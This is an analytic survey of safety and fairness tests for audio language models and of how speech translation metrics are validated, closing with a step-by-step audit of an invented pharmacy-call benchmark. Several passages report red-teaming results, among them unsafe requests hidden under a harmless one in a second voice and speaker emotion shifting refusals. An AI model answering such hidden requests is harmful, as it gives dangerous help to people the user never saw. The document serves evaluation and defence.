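In another Tier 2 task, a second voice makes an unsafe request underneath a harmless one. The models gave unsafe replies to between 5% and 15% of these recordings. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of those replies were to hidden requests that the same model handled safely when they came alone. These shares are based on only 27 to 77 unsafe replies per model.

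The awareness rate does not measure false alarms, because it counts only recordings that contain the cue. A system that told every user to fetch an adult would get a perfect score for children's voices. Wang and colleagues added harmless counterparts for one task, on unsafe background scenes. Seven of the versions averaged 46.9% correct on the unsafe scenes and 90.8% on the harmless ones, so they missed many dangers but raised few false alarms.

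### Not hearing a cue and not acting on it

A model may fail because it doesn't detect the cue, detects it but doesn't act on it, or lacks the knowledge to respond appropriately. Wang and colleagues used two controls to separate these causes, much as Miller and colleagues did with automatic judges.

In the first control, text models received the transcript with the cue written into it, for example as "The speaker is a child". The last row of the table shows the safest result among three models for the five safety cues and Gemini 3 Pro's result for bystanders. Strong models nearly always respond as expected when the cue is in the text, so the expected replies are reasonable.

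But stating the speaker's age in writing also hints that age matters, and a model that only hears the voice doesn't get that hint. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) found that such hints can help text models. The six models it tested handled recognisable dangers to children well, but not consistently when the request looked innocent. Adding a single word associated with harm improved most models' replies.

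The second control replaces the user's request with a direct question about the sound, such as whether someone else is speaking in the background. The table compares the answers with the awareness rates for bystanders. People heard the background speech 97.5% of the time.

| Model | Hears background speech when asked | Warns the user or holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 72.8% |
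| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 77.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 61.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 49.0% | 53.0% |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni answered 49% of the requests as if the user were alone. If both columns describe the same recordings, it reported hearing someone else in at least 26% of them and still answered that way. Wang and colleagues call this failure the speech grounding gap. They conclude that leading models can identify most cues when asked and respond well to cues in writing, but often don't act on the same cues in audio.

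The gap is less certain for GPT-4o-Audio, because some of its yes answers may have been guesses. If it detected the bystanders in a share h of the recordings and guessed on the rest, answering yes half the time, then h + (1 − h)/2 = 0.575, so h is only 0.15. Most of its failures could then be failures to detect the bystanders. Asking the same question about recordings without bystanders would measure how often a model answers yes by guessing.

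A similar gap exists when the words themselves are harmful. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that see video from the user's point of view. They asked the models separately what the user intended and who might be harmed, and found that models often recognised a harm and still helped cause it.

### What the grader receives

DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, grades the open-ended replies in *VoxSafeBench* without hearing the user or the assistant. It doesn't need to recognise the cue, because Wang and colleagues chose the cue and gave the grader a rubric for it. The grader only has to check whether the reply mentions the child, the anger or the bystanders. This avoids the unreliability of audio judges, but a warning in a mocking voice would get the same grade as one in a kind voice. *LALM-as-a-Judge*, a benchmark for audio judges, notes that transcript-based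 safety checks can miss vocal features including tone and emphasis.

The grades agree well with human grades. Agreement among three people and three language models on 480 replies was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Awareness rates based on DeepSeek-V3's grades were at most 3.1 points lower than those based on the human majority, and never higher.

The rubric matters more than the grader's accuracy here. A reply gets credit only if it names the cue, so an assistant that answers an angry person calmly without mentioning the anger does not count as aware. A low score can also have other causes. Kimi-Audio's awareness rate was 0.3%, but it gave direct answers to only 33.3% of the children. The other two-thirds of its replies were broken, off topic or too general to mention the child. The rate of direct answers is a better measure of how often a child receives risky instructions.

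### One neutral voice for every request

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues designed the safety test in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) to exclude vocal cues. A synthetic female voice with an American accent read 1,400 unsafe requests from 14 categories in a neutral tone. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal received every request as both text and speech. Because the words are the same and the voice never varies, a difference in safety between the two formats should come from the change from text to sound.

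A model may also seem safe because it misunderstood the question. Aloufi and colleagues therefore had a text-only judge check each reply for comprehension, and they scored only the replies that passed. Among the scored replies to spoken input, about 10% of Phi-4's and 11% of Qwen2-Audio's were unsafe. About half of the scored replies were refusals, and most of the rest were harmless answers without a refusal.

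Aloufi and colleagues report a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of about 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as the relative loss of safety from text to audio. This can't be a fall in the share of safe replies. About 11% of Qwen2-Audio's audio replies were unsafe, so it could have lost at most about 12% of its safe replies, even if every text reply had been safe. The figures may reflect refusals instead. The safety grades are also rough, because the judge's labels matched a single human annotator's in only 68% of the cases checked.

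The neutral voice is a sensible choice for this comparison, but it belongs to one speaker, apparently an adult, with one accent. The results don't show whether the same loss of safety occurs with other speakers, and they can't show whether a model would detect that a speaker is a child.

### Real voices in five languages

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, surveyed 38 speech models and found documented safety tests for 11. The tests for only three of those covered languages other than English. They then built RedVox, which appeared in June 2026. Fifty-two researchers recorded unsafe requests and social stereotypes in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, using material from existing text benchmarks. Only half agreed to have their recordings released, which left 26 voices and 3,414 items. Many volunteers felt more responsible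 for harmful words when they had to say them aloud, and many worried that someone might recognise their voice.

In the spoken condition, the model hears the harmful statement and reads a short follow-up question. In other conditions, it reads both as text, either with no audio or with a recording of silence or noise. GPT-5.5 grades the replies from text, using an automatic transcript of the speech. It can label a reply safe, controversial, unsafe or "safe by accident", which means the reply is harmless because the tested model misunderstood.

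GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were safe only by accident. Voxtral had the highest unsafe rate, 21.9%. Across the eight models, unsafe replies were about twice as common in the other four languages as in English (10.0% and 5.1%). These rates may be somewhat low because, in a check of 250 replies, GPT-5.5 found only 57% of those that people had labelled unsafe and usually labelled the rest controversial.

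Audio made harmful replies more likely even when it contained no speech. In a statistical model of all the results, adding a silent recording to the same written request multiplied the odds of an unsafe or controversial reply by about 1.7. Speech multiplied them by about 2.6 compared with text alone, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the spoken version also splits the request into two parts.

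RedVox records real speakers in invented situations. It measures how models respond to harmful content in those recordings, which Savoldi and colleagues distinguish from the cues in *VoxSafeBench*. A volunteer who reads a prepared sentence about self-harm does not sound like a person in crisis, and the grader would not detect the difference.

### Three constructs called safety

| Design | Where the risk lies | What varies | What a good score supports |
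|---|---|---|---|
| *VoxSafeBench*, Tier 2 | Voice or surroundings | The audible cue | The model responds to the cues in the test |
| Aloufi and colleagues' safety test | Words | Text or one neutral voice | The model is as safe in that voice as in writing |
| RedVox | Words | Speaker, language and type of input | The model handles harmful content from varied speakers |

A developer could truthfully call a model "safe in speech" after the second or third test, even if the model answers children exactly as it answers adults. In Kane's terms, the step from the score to the decision to release the model would then rest on an untested assumption. Conversely, a model could recognise every child in Tier 2 and still help an adult with a serious crime.

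The test designs require opposite reactions to the same voice. A model should refuse a harmful request whether the speaker is calm or furious. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that tone often changes the model's decision, and that some emotions and intensities draw more harmful replies than others. In Tier 2, however, a model fails if it ignores the speaker's anger. A good safety test must therefore specify which cues are relevant to each request, because a general score for "sensitivity to voice" would mix desirable reactions with undesirable ones.

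### The case against acting on a voice

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should consider the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the information it needs. If a task doesn't require the voice, the language model should perhaps receive only a transcript.

In their experiments, they had 43 synthetic voices make the same claim to be a great construction worker and asked models whether to promote the speaker. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. For a job selling makeup, it recommended promotion for 9 male voices and 6 female ones. In the construction test, Gemini treated male and female voices almost equally, and Qwen favoured the female ones. The samples are small, but a speaker's voice should not affect such a decision.

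*VoxSafeBench* includes a larger test of this kind. Two speakers describe identical qualifications, and the model has to say which speaker is more suitable. The fair answer is that there is no relevant difference between them. Gemini 3 Pro gave fair answers to 69% of the English competence items in text and 53% in speech when the words stated the demographic difference, but to 4% when only the voices differed.

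The question pushes models to choose, and explicitly offering a neutral option raised the average fair rate in Tier 2 from 2.8% to 14.3%. An unfair choice may also be arbitrary, for instance if a model always picks the first speaker. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the order of the speakers and calculated a net bias score:

NBS = (S − C) / (S + C + F)

The score is the percentage of all answers, including fair ones, that follow a stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. If 60% follow the stereotype, 10% go against it and 30% are fair, the score is +50%. For jobs associated with men, Gemini 3 Flash scored +39% in English and +50% in Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio stayed between −8% and +8% on all five stereotypes tested.

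The two Gemini models also detected safety cues best overall, whereas GPT-4o-Audio detected almost none. With so few models this is only weak evidence, but a model that makes more use of the voice may become both more protective and more biased.

The other two studies also found differences between speakers. In a fairness test with varied voices, Aloufi and colleagues found that the severity of unsafe replies depended on accent, with the largest gaps involving African accents for Phi-4 and Indian accents for Qwen2-Audio. In RedVox, five of eight models showed negligible or no differences between native and non-native speakers of English. The largest difference, for GPT-realtime-2, came mainly from replies that were safe by accident, which suggests that the model understood non-native speakers less well. Savoldi and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women.

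Models also misjudge speakers' traits and emotions. When Wang and colleagues asked about a speaker's education, health, income, social class or weight, Gemini 3 Pro refused only 4% of the time. Its answers about health were correct in 43% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. A study by He and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognised the emotion in 85% of the happy clips it answered but only 48% of the angry ones. The test was set in a workplace, where the European Union's AI Act generally prohibits systems that infer emotions. GPT-4o answered more than half of the requests even though it had been told about such a ban.

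Giving the model only a transcript prevents some of these problems, because two speakers with the same transcript get the same treatment, apart from random variation in the replies. But a child whose words could be an adult's then gets the adult's answer. Transcripts also aren't entirely neutral, because recognition errors depend on accent. Wang and colleagues discarded clips that a speech recogniser had transcribed badly, which removed 9.2% of the African English clips, 6.8% of the Indian English clips and at most 5.3% of the clips in any Chinese variety.

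Some tasks can't be done safely without the voice. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concerns assistants shared by several people, which have to recognise who is speaking before they reveal someone's schedule. In the version of this test within *VoxSafeBench*, six of the eight model versions did no better than chance at telling the owner of a secret from an impostor. Speaker recognition also worries He and colleagues, because laws such as the Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois require written consent before a company collects a voiceprint.

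A possible compromise is a separate detector that passes on one relevant fact, such as that a child may be speaking, and withholds the rest of the voice. Text models respond well to such written cues, as the first control showed. The detector would still make mistakes, and when few callers are children, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers are children and the detector correctly classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults. It flags 45 children and 95 adults, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are adults.

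If a system mistakes an adult for a child when giving advice about a light bulb, the adult hears one unnecessary sentence about supervision. If it refuses to discuss bank accounts with anyone it takes for a child, the same error rate could keep many adults with high voices from using a service they need. Evaluators can account for this by testing adults who sound young alongside children, and by reporting warnings separately from refusals.

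## What agreement with human ratings hides, and which tests reveal it

Developers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. COMETKiwi does well on this check for speech translation systems, yet it scores exactly 50% when the right translation depends on prosody. Agreement with human ratings can hide this failure because such cases are rare in ordinary test sets and many raters don't hear the speaker.

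### Forty pairs in a thousand

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of translations, each with one correct and one incorrect version, and the speaker's tone decides which is correct in 40 of them. A metric that is perfect on the other 960 and guesses on the 40 gets about 980 right, or 98%. On 400 contrast pairs, in which tone always decides, the same metric scores about 50%. The 95% margin of error for guessing is

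1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points in either direction. Ties aside, there is no such margin if the set includes both recordings of every sentence and the metric receives only the words, as with COMETKiwi on ContraProST.

More generally, let r be the share of pairs that depend on tone and a the metric's accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = (1 − r)a + r/2

A metric that was equally accurate on all pairs would score a, so ignoring tone lowers the score by r(a − 1/2). When r is 4%, the drop is at most 2 points.

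Real metrics also make other mistakes, so the small loss from ignoring tone is hard to detect. If two metrics are 90% accurate on pairs that don't depend on tone, one that ignores tone scores 88.4% overall, and one that handles tone as well as everything else scores 90%. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Evaluators would need 10,000 ordinary pairs to find 400 that depend on tone.

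The 4% is invented, but Züfle and colleagues acknowledge that the voice may be decisive in only a small fraction of translations.

### What the raters saw and heard

At the speech translation competition IWSLT, most raters whose working conditions are documented have worked from text. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024) describes how 77 professional translators rated the 2023 systems. Working without audio or video, they read each source segment and its translation, along with the system's output for the neighbouring segments, and gave a score from 0 to 100.

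*Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024) reports the same for that year. The material included videos from the British broadcaster ITV and the fitness company Peloton, so translators rated subtitles without the picture or the sound. An interpreter who marked errors in Japanese translations also worked from transcripts. Some traces of sound survive in writing, such as the note "(Gelächter)", German for laughter, in one example in the instructions to raters.

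In 2023, one group of raters listened to English talks while continuously rating a German translation as it appeared on the screen. Their scores for five systems correlated at 0.95 with those of the translators who only read. This is good evidence that reading was enough to compare these systems on prepared talks. But we can learn little about tone from this correlation, because a few errors of tone would hardly change a system's average.

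Raters at WMT watched the source video when they judged translations of speech in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that even the best systems scored lowest on speech for most language pairs, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts. A rater who read the same faulty transcript might not have noticed these errors. However, the raters gave each clip a single score, and the English clips averaged 145 words, so one misread tone would have little effect on the score.

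*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) compared people who read the output of ten text translation systems with people who heard a synthetic voice read it aloud. This can show whether a translation is easy to follow by ear, but not whether it preserves a speaker's tone, because that requires hearing the source as well.

In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for translation between English and three Nigerian languages, raters judged 300 pairs of recordings from the sound alone and another 300 with the source text added. Evaluators could measure how often the voice changes a judgment by having people rate the same items with and without the source recording.

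Raters also need questions that suit the translation's use. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), three people rated each item and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. Podcast raters said whether they would listen to a full episode translated like that, while raters of medical conversations judged the accuracy of the translation and its technical terms.

*The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how well systems conveyed the speaker's intent. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a 5-point scale. A comparison of transcripts would miss any part of that gap that comes from the voice.

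### How ratings pass the omission on

Suppose a rater reads the transcript T(a) of a recording a and a translation y. The rating h can then depend only on those two texts and on the rater's random error e:

h = g(T(a), y) + e

A developer now trains a metric to predict h and gives it the recording. The best possible prediction is g(T(a), y), which is the same for every way of saying the words. Access to the recording can help the metric recognise the words, but responding to tone makes its predictions of these ratings worse.

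This applies to some of the data in IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for metrics that may use audio. Its training set combines ratings from IWSLT 2023, WMT 2024 and WMT 2025. The translators who provided ratings in the 2023 data never heard the recordings that a metric with audio input receives. The competition evaluates metrics by their correlation with new human ratings from 2026, but its description does not specify whether those raters heard the talks.

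If they only read transcripts, the comparison could favour the wrong metric. Take the 1,000 pairs again and suppose that in the 40 that depend on tone, the raters always choose the translation that fits the most common reading of the words. That reading is correct in 20 of them. One metric ignores tone and makes the same choices as the raters, while another gets every pair right:

| Metric | Correct choices | Agreement with raters who read |
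|---|---|---|
| Ignores tone | 98% | 100% |
| Uses tone correctly | 100% | 98% |

Raters who work from transcripts judge only the text, so their agreement with a text metric has the same weakness as agreement between two text metrics. If the raters hear the source, the better metric leads, but only by 2 points. Evaluators therefore need both ratings from listeners and tests that focus on the rare cases.

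### Five tests and what they prove

| Test | What counts as a pass | A pass proves | A failure proves | False conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | The metric gets well over 50% right | The cue moves the score in the right direction on these items | The score does not reliably follow the cue on these items | A metric that passes can handle every kind of tone |
| Masking | The system's score falls sharply when evaluators hide a channel | The channel, or something else the mask disturbed, affected the output | The system can get a similar score on this test set without the channel | A system that fails never uses the channel |
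| Shuffled sources | Agreement with raters falls sharply when evaluators swap in the wrong source | Something in the source affects the metric's score | The agreement comes mostly from the output alone | A metric that passes uses the voice |
| Internal probes | A small classifier recovers the cue from the model's vectors | The vectors contain information about the cue | This classifier could not extract the cue | A model that has the information uses it |
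| Component probes | The judge completes one step correctly by itself | The judge can do that step in that format | The step is a weak point in that format | A judge that can do each step can also combine them |

SpeechQE is a reminder of how easily such a conclusion can go wrong, since it passed the shuffling test but failed on prosody.

Contrast pairs are the most direct test of a metric, because they show whether the score changes correctly when only the tone changes. The other tests are more useful for explaining a failure. If a metric fails on contrast pairs and its scores barely change when the sources are shuffled, it probably ignores the source. If shuffling changes its scores a lot, internal probes can help show whether its encoder has discarded the tone.

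A set of contrast pairs has to be large enough to distinguish a metric's accuracy from guessing. With 50 pairs, the margin of error for guessing is about 14 points, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence that the metric does better than chance. Evaluators should also publish the share of ties and the accuracy of human listeners on the same pairs.

Evaluators need a random sample from the intended use to learn how often tone matters in practice, because even a perfect set of contrast pairs doesn't show this. Suppose a metric is 95% accurate when tone is irrelevant and 50% accurate, no better than chance, when it matters. If tone matters in 1% of science podcasts and 30% of calls to a crisis line, the metric's overall accuracy is 94.6% for the podcasts and 81.5% for the calls.

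### When a text metric is enough

Text metrics are practical. A developer can run one after every change to a system, and an overlap metric always gives the same output the same score, using a calculation anyone can check. Current alternatives are also weak, since judges that receive the audio often do no better than chance on tone. A metric with a known omission may be safer than a judge whose errors are hard to predict.

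Simple metrics can also match people's preferences well. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) asked 119 people to choose the better of two automatic transcripts of English audiobooks, given a correct transcript. Word error rate agreed with their choices 75% of the time. Character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters instead of words, agreed 86% of the time, partly because it doesn't count a small spelling difference as a whole wrong word. The best metric based on a language model agreed slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

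Sharma and colleagues withheld the audio so that people would judge only the transcripts. That suits a metric for transcripts, since users read the transcripts. But the percentages leave out the harder cases, because they cover only the 48% of comparisons on which the raters were unanimous.

Text metrics often rank speech translation systems correctly too. In all twelve comparisons by Sperber and colleagues, COMET's scores for whole systems had a linear correlation of at least 0.96 with the translators' ratings, and the correlation reached 0.94 with those of raters who listened to the talks. Rank correlations with the translators' ratings fell as low as 0.68, so COMET was less reliable at ordering similar systems.

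This defence holds for claims about words, such as "this system translates the content of lectures accurately". A broader claim first requires checking that tone rarely changes the right answer in the material the system will handle. Evidence from prepared talks may not apply to conversations. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* now includes television series and call-centre conversations, where sarcasm and impatience are probably more common than in lectures.

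A text metric is also only good enough when rare mistakes do little harm. It may suffice for a lecture translator that misses one joke in 500 sentences, but not for a medical assistant that misses one caller in 500 who is struggling to breathe.

The gap between two systems' scores must also be larger than the error caused by what the metric ignores. Suppose system A translates the words correctly in 92% of segments but ignores tone, while system B gets the words right in 91% and also handles tone correctly. If tone matters in 4% of segments and A gets half of those right by chance, A's true accuracy is 0.92 × 0.98, or 90.2%. A text metric would still rank A first, even though B is more accurate at 91%. This can easily happen when evaluators compare a system that translates from a transcript with one that translates directly from audio. Under the same assumptions, if A led by 5 points, the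 metric would be right to rank it first.

Scores can be compared only when they come from the same material. When Sperber and colleagues pooled results from TED talks and scientific presentations, COMET's correlation with the ratings fell to between −0.36 and 0.00, depending on the target language. A developer therefore can't use a COMET score that is satisfactory for one kind of talk as the standard for another.

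Finally, developers must not have optimised their systems for the metric. At WMT25, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues don't establish the cause, though they note that some teams had used one of the ranking's automatic judges as a reward in training.

### Auditing an imaginary benchmark

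CallTest is an invented benchmark with 1,000 recorded calls to a pharmacy. Two voice assistants answer each call aloud. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller and both replies, and a text-only judge chooses the better reply. The developers report that the judge agrees with human raters on 94% of the calls, and they say that CallTest measures "how well an assistant responds to callers". A hospital wants to use it to choose an assistant for its night line. An auditor could proceed as follows:

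1. Write down the claim and the use. People who call a hospital at night may be frightened, confused or out of breath, so responding well includes noticing how they sound.

2. Trace each channel through the scoring. The recogniser removes the caller's voice and the assistants' voices, so the judge can't respond to either. The auditor should also correct a sample of transcripts by hand, in case the recogniser makes more mistakes with one assistant's voice than with the other's.

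3. Find out what the human raters received. Here they read the transcripts, so the 94% shows agreement with readers and provides no evidence about tone.

4. Repeat some of the ratings with sound. One panel reads the transcripts of 400 calls and two other panels listen to the recordings. Listeners can replay each recording. As in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, the rating page stays open for at least as long as the audio lasts. Suppose the two listening panels prefer different replies in 12 calls, while the readers and the first listening panel differ in 36. Ordinary disagreement accounts for about 12 of those 36. The other 24 suggest that hearing the voices changes the preferred reply in roughly 6% of calls.

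5. Listen to the 36 calls. If most of them involve mild sarcasm about waiting times, the omission may be tolerable. If even a few involve callers who need urgent help, it isn't, however small the percentage.

6. Build contrast pairs. Volunteers record 200 sentences in two tones each, and the auditor writes a suitable reply for each tone. Ten listeners check every recording, and the auditor replaces any that fewer than nine of them match to the intended reply. The current judge can't exceed 50% on the resulting 400 comparisons, so the set is mainly useful for testing a replacement that receives audio. Suppose the replacement gets 244 right, or 61%. It is right about both recordings of 60 sentences, about one recording of 124 and about neither recording of 16. If there are no ties, it chose the same reply for both recordings of those 124 sentences, so the voice changed its choice for only 76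 of the 200.

7. Find the step that fails. Suppose the new judge names the caller's emotion correctly in 85% of the recordings and chooses the right reply from a written label 95% of the time. If it worked in two steps, it should be right in about 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%, of comparisons. The auditor should therefore have it write down the emotion before it chooses a reply, and then run the test again.

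8. Add pairs in which the voice should make no difference. Speakers with different accents make the same request in the same mood. If the judge changes its choice more often than when it grades the same recording twice, it may be reacting to the accent.

9. Test how the replies sound. An actor records the same apology once in a warm voice and once in a bored one. If listeners clearly prefer the warm version and the judge doesn't, its scores leave out the assistant's delivery.

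10. Report the results separately and narrow the claim. The developers can keep the text score as a measure of whether the replies contain the right information. Next to it, they should publish the result on contrast pairs, the share of ties and the listeners' own accuracy. The hospital can then use the text score to reject assistants that give wrong doses or opening hours, and have nurses listen to how the remaining ones answer callers who sound unwell.
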